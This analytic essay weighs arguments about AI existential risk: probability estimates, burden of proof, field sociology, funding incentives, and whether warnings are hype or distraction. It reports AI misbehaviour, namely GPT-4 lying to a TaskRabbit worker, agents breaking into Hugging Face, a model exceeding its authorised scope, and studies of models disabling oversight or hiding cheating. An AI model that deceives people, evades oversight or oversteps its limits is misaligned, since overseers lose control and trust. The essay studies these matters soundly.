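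Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about probability estimates. Their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describes such figures as speculation laundered through "pseudo-quantification". Christiano concedes much of this. In his first lecture he says nobody has a quantitative model of an AI takeover or a class of similar past events to compare it with, so any probability is a subjective opinion. He then offers his own, roughly even odds if people build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can.

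Waiting to see who is right would be a poor test even if it were safe. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years at 50% and another puts it at 1%. If three years pass without a takeover, the result favours the second person's estimate by only about two to one (0.99 to 0.5). If there is a takeover, the evidence for the first person's estimate will come too late to be useful.

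The parts of the case are easier to test than the whole. Researchers have begun to check whether trained models disable oversight, whether they behave differently when they recognise a test, and whether penalties remove cheating or only conceal it. Some results have gone against the sceptics. Khlaaf's demand is reasonable for each of these steps, but it doesn't justify ignoring the overall conclusion, because the opposite claim, that advanced AI will remain under control, is equally hard to prove in advance.

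Much of the remaining disagreement is about who has to prove what. Yampolskiy places the burden on developers, who should have to show that their AI is safe, as the makers of any other product should. He says this standard is very high and perhaps impossible to meet, since nobody can even show that a particular dog is safe with everyone. Applied strictly, it would forbid advanced AI. Xing places the burden on those who want new laws. Under that approach, companies could build a dangerous system as long as nobody could yet trace the steps from it to a catastrophe. Khlaaf's example of nuclear facilities suggests a position in between. She praises the "rigorous and regulated engineering standard" behind them, and engineers under such a standard must protect against accidents that have never happened.

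The size of the possible loss doesn't settle who has the burden of proof either. Yampolskiy writes that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, seems to count against the sceptics. The researchers in Noema compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. They are right that the calculation would put AI ahead of every problem short of extinction, however remote the danger, because infinity times any probability above zero is still infinity. It would also justify racing to build AI if there were a tiny chance that only AI could save humanity from something else.

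Yoshua Bengio gives a better answer in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager because the probabilities aren't tiny. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the case for precautions doesn't depend on infinite stakes. People buy insurance against much less likely events. But this argument depends on the probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate well enough to guide policy. Someone who distrusts every estimate can still favour measures that make sense across a wide range of probabilities, as the liability and security standards that Narayanan and Kapoor propose seem to. Halting development is much more expensive and harder to justify without some confidence that the risk is high.

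The two sides disagree about at least one thing that events could settle fairly soon. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan said his framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, for example if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Christiano expects AI to start speeding up AI research within a year or two. If that happens and capabilities jump, Narayanan's framework would fail by his own account. If AI writes most of the code and progress still comes in small steps, Christiano's timetable will look much too short.

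## How do careers, funding and professional norms affect what researchers say?

Krueger thought his colleagues dismissed AI risk partly because they hadn't read the arguments, and partly because the field's history had taught them to distrust grand claims about machine intelligence, including frightening ones. Other explanations also concern the profession rather than the arguments. Researchers may have been protecting their field from outsiders. They may have worried privately and wrongly assumed that their colleagues did not. Or their careers may have given them a reason to ignore the risk.

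### AI winters and the 2009 panel

An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest in AI collapse after inflated promises fail. Historians usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that started in the late 1980s. Anybody who talked about human-level intelligence afterwards risked sounding like the people who had made those promises, so it was safer to promise something narrower, such as a better speech recogniser. The fear that machines will escape human control became disreputable along with the hope that they will solve every problem, because both assume that somebody will build very intelligent machines.

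The best record of mainstream opinion just before deep learning comes from a panel that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz convened in 2008 as president of the AAAI. After months of emails and calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. Three of them, Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, later criticised alarm about AI.

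Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup on these subjects suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were. But the panellists had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and they wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that technical work could help show how likely one was. This skepticism seems closer to informed rejection than to unexamined dismissal, although Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the panel, did not say how much of the technical case it had read.

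The field's disappointments clearly influenced the panel. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, explained that the biologists of 1975 had faced urgent, fast-moving developments, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and its scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing after the hopes of earlier years. Decades of missed targets are reasonable grounds for expecting a field to miss the next one, but they are much weaker evidence about whether very intelligent machines would be safe if they did arrive. The chairs gave almost no reasons on that question, even though the panel wanted scientists to share their "rationale" for feeling comfortable.

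If researchers were calm because progress was slow, they should have begun to worry when it sped up, even without hearing a new argument. Selman described this change in *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides. In 2009 the panel had seen no great urgency, and warnings from outside AI had seemed "too alarmist". Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. This was Selman's own impression of his colleagues, but he had co-chaired the panel and was not a campaigner.

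If the winters had instead left a taboo, senior researchers in the AI Impacts surveys should have been less worried than junior ones, and they weren't. Few people now in the field can remember a winter anyway. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Only 20% said they had published their first NLP research before 2009, the earliest in 1985. Most of the others must know about the winters secondhand.

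Those stories may still have had some effect. In the same survey, 30% of respondents expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, meaning that funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak, and 62% expected one within thirty. But some of these respondents may have meant only that a few rich companies would take over the research, or that NLP would merge with the rest of AI.

The AI winters probably explain why human-level AI was an embarrassing subject before 2012 and why serious people thought they had plenty of time. They are a poor explanation for scepticism among researchers who joined after deep learning took off and have seen mostly success.

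### Keeping outsiders out

Krueger writes that colleagues often dismiss worries about extinction as unscientific because no safe experiment could settle whether an AI system will kill everyone. When scientists mark off their field by calling other people's claims unscientific, sociologists call it boundary work, a term Thomas Gieryn introduced in 1983. Astronomers do it when they exclude astrologers, so it isn't necessarily bad. But scientists can also do it to protect their funding and authority, and the term applies whether or not the people they exclude are wrong.

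The 2009 panel fits the description well. Horvitz and Selman attributed talk of radical outcomes to "the general public, science-fiction writers, and futurists", and contrasted "non-experts" who felt a sense of urgency with scientists who felt comfortable. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that study, known as AI100, back to the panel. AI100 contributors later used the contrast with the movies that Russell objected to. Yet insiders had once worried about this too. Krueger points out that Alan Turing himself said people should expect machines to take control.

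The people who revived safety concerns also seemed odd to academics, which made the concerns easier to dismiss. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute outside any university and also wrote Harry Potter fan fiction. Many prominent safety researchers say his writings, including the fan fiction, influenced their decision to join the field. Krueger told the magazine that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

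Academics didn't reject safety research in every form, since they accepted it when safety researchers wrote ordinary machine-learning papers. Silva found that safety papers have become much more common at leading conferences, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia. This doesn't show that academics had no objection to the underlying claim, because a reviewer can accept a paper on interpretability without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Safety researchers were also partly responsible for their separation from academia. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that those outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy.

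Safety researchers also draw boundaries around their field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that safety researchers and organisations don't talk about AI safety as if it included every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. One reason they give is that these people tend to define the field's goal by catastrophic risks from future systems. Under that definition, someone who works on biased loan software would not count as a safety researcher.

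*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the AI safety field maintains itself. They call the field an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and study four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk, gets a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the forums. The same community gives her both the arguments and the career advice, so coming to doubt the arguments could also harm her career.

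Ahmed is a critic of the field. The podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarises her view that the community props itself up by reproducing its own urgency. She and her colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so they can't show that safety researchers are more closed than, say, linguists. Most academics start by joining a reading group and then taking a job with people who share their interests.

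Transformer reports that researchers must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, and that its moderators say working on alignment professionally isn't enough. It also reports that funders and researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, friends and partners. These details are harder to find in other sources. A reader objected in a comment on the article that most participants in MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, publish at mainstream conferences, and that people from *AI 2027* had worked closely with people from *AI as Normal Technology*. If this is right, the community is more open than the article suggests.

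*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in the field, suggests that safety researchers agree with one another less than outsiders may suppose. Many named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected. This counts against the crudest version of critics' worry that closed networks produce groupthink. But people who decide that the risk is negligible tend to leave the field, or never join it, so interviews with those who remain can't show how well the community treats that opinion.

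One team of researchers has criticised safety research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. According to Transformer, the team compares this work to ape language research fifty years ago, when insularity and confirmation bias undermined well-intentioned work. They warn that researchers who already fear rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. They take the risk of scheming seriously, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as boundary work.

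### Did worried researchers think they were alone?

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group misjudge what most of the others believe. Suppose 40% of a department worry about AI, but each of them thinks hardly anyone else does. They keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, and everyone takes the silence to mean that nobody is worried. This could explain why researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave substantial probabilities of catastrophe but rarely mentioned the subject at work.

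The NLP Community Metasurvey provides a rare direct test. In May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues asked natural language processing (NLP) researchers whether they agreed with 32 statements and what percentage of their colleagues would agree. The results cover 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. Respondents predicted their colleagues' agreement by choosing one of five bands, such as 20–40%. The averages below come from the 2023 version of the paper and count each band at its midpoint.

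| Statement, shortened | Share who agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
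| Governments should regulate language technology | 41% | 35% |
| An NLP winter will come within ten years | 30% | 38% |
| An NLP winter will come within thirty years | 62% | 51% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |

On average, researchers estimated the share of their colleagues who thought a catastrophe plausible to within one percentage point. They were also nearly right about how many thought AGI should be a priority. This suggests that pluralistic ignorance was not what kept worried researchers quiet, since it should have led them to underestimate how many colleagues thought a catastrophe plausible.

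Respondents underestimated, by 16 percentage points, how many colleagues expected a revolution on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This is weak evidence that researchers hide a belief in powerful AI, because respondents underestimated support for all nine views that at least 70% of them held, including the view that their own field is good for the world. The gaps ranged from 14 to 29 points. People who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, so they underestimate how common popular views are.

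An accurate average can also hide a lot of individual error. If 65% of respondents had chosen the 20–40% band and 35% the 40–60% band, the average prediction would be

0.65 × 30 + 0.35 × 50 = 37%.

But the average would also be 37% if 30% of respondents had chosen 0–20%, 25% had chosen 20–40%, 25% had chosen 40–60% and 20% had chosen 60–80%. Three in ten would then have thought worried colleagues were rare, and they might well have kept quiet. The result therefore rules out a misjudgement shared by most of the field, but some researchers could still have misjudged how many of their colleagues were worried.

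The 36% figure also needs careful interpretation. Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and that they would have agreed with something milder. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by a member of the survey team, adds that respondents interpreted the question in many ways, and that some were thinking of unreliable software leading to a weapons launch. A person can fear that without believing in instrumental convergence. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely than others to agree.

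One reader of that post wrote that they had expected fewer language researchers to take AGI seriously. This is only one comment, but people who worried about AI may have misjudged the views of other researchers in the field more than those researchers misjudged each other's.

The survey is now dated, because Michael and colleagues ran it several months before ChatGPT came out. More than a third of respondents had found it through Twitter, where people argued about these questions in public and could learn what others thought. Researchers in 2012 may have had a much poorer idea of their colleagues' opinions, but nobody asked them. The survey also didn't ask whether people felt free to speak. A researcher can know that a third of her colleagues share her worry and still say nothing because her head of department doesn't share it.

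### Who gains from dismissing the risk?

Russell argues that AI researchers resist the thought that success in their field could be harmful. That thought is unwelcome to anyone who has spent a career working towards that success, whether or not they own shares in an AI company. A simpler explanation is that people deny the danger because they make money from AI. If so, researchers in companies should be less worried than those in universities.

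Karanam reports that in the UCL survey, about 3% of researchers in both academia and industry named existential risk as their main worry. Overall, only about 126 people gave that answer, or 3.4% of 3,718 respondents. If a quarter of all respondents worked in industry, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 1.3 percentage points, so the survey could have missed a one-third difference between their rates.

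Michael and colleagues asked whether private firms have too much influence over the field, and 82% of academics agreed, compared with 58% of people in industry. This was the strongest link they found between any demographic group and any opinion, with a correlation of −0.25. Any link between working in industry and answers to the catastrophe question was weaker. It was not among their ten largest correlations, so it was at most about 0.19. In Field's small survey, industry respondents were not consistently more or less worried than academics.

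So there is little evidence that a company salary makes researchers dismiss the risk. But these comparisons don't test Russell's argument, because professors have built careers on the success of AI too. Many professors also depend on companies. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study state-of-the-art models.

A financial interest in AI evidently doesn't always stop people from seeing the risk, since some believe in the danger and build the technology anyway. Introducing an interview with Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has been documenting how AI researchers think about their work, Zershaaneh Qureshi says that some of them believe there is a chance their technology will kill everyone. Sun describes one who thought AI systems deserved a future more than people do, though she doesn't consider this a common view.

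Krueger's *New Scientist* article illustrates why with a hypothetical system that has a 99% chance of making its owner phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping control and killing everyone. He writes that many people might deploy it. An owner could understand these odds and still go ahead, because they would get most of the benefit but bear only a tiny part of the risk, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths (1% of 8 billion people).

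Commercial interest probably influences what researchers say in public more than what they tell an anonymous survey. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and blog posts before publication, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get through the review. A former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. These are anonymous complaints about one company, but they suggest how a worried researcher could look unconcerned.

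### Who gains from the warnings?

People who warn about AI risk also have financial and professional interests. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. A safety researcher who concluded that the risk was negligible would have to explain this to a funder that assumes the opposite when making grants, and might lose their job, reputation and friends.

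People who are already worried about AI choose to work on safety, so the high level of worry among safety researchers isn't evidence that money influenced them. Likewise, someone who thinks AI is harmless has good reason to build it, so sceptics may have held that belief before they were paid to work on AI. A fair test would track people over time to see whether their opinions changed after they took a job, which none of the surveys has done.

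The limited evidence also counts against a simple financial explanation for safety researchers' views. According to Transformer, the average doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median pay for technical staff at OpenAI, so a student who chooses academic safety research over a company job gives up a lot of money. The early advocates took up the subject when it attracted ridicule and few grants. Neither point applies to someone who joined the field last year and works on safety at an AI company, where pay and prestige are high. Status among friends may also matter more than salary, though it is harder to measure.

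### What a motive can and can't tell us

A motive affects how much we should trust somebody's word. Suppose an engineer with shares in an AI company would say that AI is safe 90% of the time if it really were safe, and 80% of the time if it weren't. Someone who starts with no opinion either way and hears her say it should raise their probability that AI is safe from 50% to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

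If a researcher's career or funding would lead her to call a model safe whatever it did, her statement is nearly worthless as evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger either. The same reasoning applies to a safety researcher who would report an alarming result whatever the model did.

A person's financial interests don't matter when they offer an argument that others can check. The off-switch argument, for instance, is just as strong or weak whether the person making it has shares in an AI company or a grant from Coefficient Giving. Tobacco companies had a financial reason to deny that smoking causes cancer, so people were right to ignore their denials. But researchers established the link by comparing smokers with non-smokers, and they would have found it whatever the companies' motives were.

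Motives matter more for claims that others can't easily check, such as a personal estimate of the chance of extinction. For these claims, it helps to look for people who speak against their own interest. A safety researcher who reports that a worrying behaviour disappeared under better testing deserves extra trust, as does a sceptic who admits that an incident surprised him. Employees of AI companies who say their products could kill everyone also seem to be speaking against their own interest, unless the warnings help sell the products.

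## Are the warnings themselves hype?

Several prominent researchers who study the harm AI already does believe the warnings help sell AI products. They include the linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In their view, people who talk about extinction overstate what AI systems can do, advertise the companies that build them and draw attention away from the people AI is hurting today.

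Unlike LeCun, who is relaxed about the technology, these critics want governments to restrain it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied through DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the institute's proposals, such as ways to tell synthetic media from real, but objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype" that came with them. The institute had written about "powerful digital minds" and left out exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few hands. The critics also said that calling software a mind shifts responsibility away from the people who build it. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

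In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender list more of these harms, including wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, management software that cheats workers of wages, and the traumatic job of labelling toxic material so that chatbots don't repeat it. They also write that language models have no understanding of text and no ability to reason. Someone who believes that has little reason to consider whether a very capable system would resist being switched off, and Hanna and Bender don't discuss it. Because they reject the technical case's premise about capability, we can't judge from their article how well they know the rest of the case.

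Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and turns them into fears. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the word with Cory Doctorow's complaint about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering investors, meaning his claim that Meta is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds is repeating that sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applies the idea to AI.

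Some critics do repeat companies' inflated claims when they warn about a technology, a habit known as criti-hype, but calling a warning criti-hype doesn't show that it is false. Suppose a carmaker boasts that its car reaches 250 kilometres an hour, and a campaigner accepts that figure and says nobody should drive that fast. Whether the campaigner has a point depends on how fast the car can go.

Critics make three claims that can be checked separately: that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, serve AI companies, and exaggerate what AI can do.

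### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Sara Hooker, who then led the nonprofit laboratory Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat in 2023 that existential risk was a "fringe topic" at a recent machine-learning conference, although outsiders treated it as the dominant view. She thought it was good that some researchers work on long-term risks, but said the attention they received took "visibility and resources" away from people working on the models that millions use every day. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face repeated Gebru's comparison of this attention to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a website with so much traffic that nobody else can get through.

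Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens among the public. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

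Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or the impact they would have. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the *P*-values because they were testing many hypotheses. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
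|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
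| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have dropped. Five of those six ratings went up instead, mostly by amounts too small to distinguish from chance.

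The exception is in the second study, where the impact people expected from immediate harms dropped by 0.42. This drop only just misses the threshold, and a critic could fairly call it a hint of distraction. But the third study doesn't support it. The effect there was +0.11 with an unadjusted *P*-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true effect in that study probably lay between −0.18 and +0.40, well above −0.42.

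Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured worry, so they don't settle whether warnings about extinction draw funding and attention away from other AI harms. Some people who worry about extinction think they do. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in citing the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had told VentureBeat in 2023 that worry is "in infinite supply" while research funding and attention are limited. A participant can rate their worry about both extinction and biased hiring software 9 out of 10, but a foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar reservation, that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open its effects on funding, expertise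 and regulators' attention.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Whether this took money from other research depends on where it would have gone otherwise. A donor who cares about extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics, in which case researchers who study discrimination lost nothing. But when a government agency has a fixed budget for AI research, a grant for alignment leaves less for other work. Measuring the effect would require following such budgets over several years and comparing agencies that took up existential risk with similar ones that didn't.

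The warnings have certainly reached the political agenda. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the language of extinction. This shows that politicians added a subject, but not that they dropped another, and some refused to. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee in Britain concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

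News coverage in 2026 gives the critics better evidence. In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the summer's hacks by AI agents produced only "a smattering of headlines", orders of magnitude less coverage than Jacob Coxon's resignation and predictions. Hacks that had actually happened thus got less attention than a forecast of extinction. Still, Coxon's posts can't have displaced the first reports of the hacks, which came out weeks earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves attribute the limited coverage to the fact that hacks are in the news every day and these ones did no known harm to ordinary people. Both would have been true even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

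Warning about extinction may not be the best way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Coxon's resignation ten months after they wrote suggests that extinction can at least get people's attention. Campaigners who want regulation still have good reason to talk about present harms as well.

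### Do the warnings serve the companies?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening arguments for regulation. Jernite worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that govern it. He said that some of the people warning of extinction wanted a licensing regime for AI, and that the warnings helped companies claim they should write the rules.

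Companies could plausibly profit from fear in both ways, but the effects would differ. If warnings weaken the case for regulation, companies should face fewer demands for it after a prominent warning. If warnings lead to regulatory capture, there should be more rules, with terms that suit the largest companies. A critic who counts either outcome as confirmation makes the claim very hard to test.

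The claim about investment has some support. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies make AGI central to their sales pitch to investors. It cites a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, was already worth $30 billion. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender told *National Geographic* that when companies say "AI" they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

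Investors evidently pay for the promise of superintelligence, but it is much less clear that they pay more because someone says it might kill them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler account of the boom, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. On this account, warnings and investment rose together because ChatGPT led to both.

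Not all AI companies sell their products this way. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, told Fortune (2023) that spending all our time debating extinction by a superintelligent machine was "an absurd use of our time". He preferred to talk about armies of fake accounts on social media. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls other companies' warnings "doom trolling" and asks them to explain the benefits of their tools and justify the costs, as ordinary consumer companies do. He is right that a company can sell a chatbot without mentioning the end of the world. But a company that does so also has a commercial reason, since most customers would rather not hear that a product is dangerous.

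The reaction to Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was bad publicity for the AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described them as "in full panic" about public hostility, and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of racing blindly to build "a death machine", and even the Republican Ted Cruz, who had mostly stressed beating China, said guardrails were necessary. Bernie Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence. Months earlier, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, had criticised him for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. If enacted, Sanders's proposals would cost the companies far more than they could earn from frightening advertising.

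This is evidence about effects, and an advertising campaign can backfire. The behaviour of people who resign is better evidence of motives. Geoffrey Hinton left Google and Coxon left Anthropic before they gave their best-known warnings, so neither needed to help his former employer sell anything. They could still have wanted attention, or a clear conscience. Meredith Whittaker called Hinton's warnings an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who hadn't shown up when Gebru and Mitchell were taking risks to oppose dangerous corporate decisions. Her complaint gives critics a reason to resent him, but it implies he is sincere.

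Companies also gave up time and sales in 2026. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a two-week August pause in the reinforcement-learning training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported that it had stopped using some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, according to the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

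Withholding a model is more expensive than issuing a statement, since rivals can win the company's customers in the meantime. Calling a model too brilliant to release would at least promote it, but OpenAI's reason was a defect, and business customers have little use for an agent that does things nobody authorised.

These decisions are better evidence that OpenAI fears accidents than that it fears extinction. They came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a company would want to avoid another embarrassing incident and possible lawsuits even if it did not fear extinction. Most of the pauses with a known length were also short, and a firm could pause for two weeks, reassure the public and lose very little.

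Critics also suspect other motives for the warnings. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. A writer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute called such statements a way to "manufacture public trust". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a suspicion that calls to slow down come from a desire to cut the enormous sums companies are spending on a race none of them can win. Critics have therefore explained warnings both as a way to attract capital and as a way to spend less of it. Either explanation could be true of a particular company at a particular time. But if critics treat a warning as marketing, a pause as public relations and continued development as hypocrisy, nothing a company does could count in its favour. Heidy Khlaaf demanded that predictions of extinction be falsifiable, and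 theories about motives should meet the same standard.

Internal documents could settle the question in some cases. If they showed that executives privately thought the danger negligible while warning of it in public, the charge of marketing would be justified. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the public was struck by the revelation that many executives put a high probability on doom and are racing to build superintelligence anyway. That reflects badly on the executives, but it suggests their warnings are sincere.

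Many critics don't claim that the warnings are insincere. In a passage from *The AI Con* that Religion News Service quotes, Bender and Hanna accept that some people who sign public statements about AI risk are genuinely concerned, though they accuse others of running a con. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares going to a conference on the dangers of AGI to attending a church service for someone else's faith. He met friendly people with an "unshakable belief in imagined threats". Thomas Dietterich told VentureBeat that he doesn't question the sincerity of organisations that warn of extinction, but noted that they raise money by convincing donors the danger is real. He added that researchers like him get funding by convincing agencies and companies that better AI will bring benefits.

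Narayanan and Kapoor complain that few people have considered that the warnings might be sincere but wrong. This seems the best version of scepticism about the warnings because it needs no theory about anyone's motives, though sceptics still have to argue that the warnings are wrong.

### Do the warnings exaggerate what AI can do?

One of the most famous stories about a scheming machine comes from GPT-4's system card, a document OpenAI published in 2023 about the model's training and failures. GPT-4 got a human worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The historian Yuval Noah Harari is among those who have retold the story, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that his version is nearly identical to OpenAI's. But OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions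 with which people had helped the model, and the story owes part of its force to that omission.

GPT-4 did produce the lie, which is worth knowing, but the story exaggerated its role by giving the impression that it thought up the plan and carried it out alone. Quanta Magazine suggests that OpenAI had a motive for making its product sound scarier than it was, because such stories are "the best advertising money can’t buy". Carelessness would also explain why OpenAI left out the humans' part. Either way, sceptics of the story were right to ask what the humans had done.

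Critics have also dismissed claims that later held up. In their Scientific American article, Hanna and Bender attacked OpenAI's claim that its systems could solve problems that were not in their training data. They pointed out that nobody could test this while OpenAI refused to describe the data, and they cited its technical reports as examples of "junk science". The complaint about secrecy was fair, because a model that appears to reason through an exam may have been trained on the answers.

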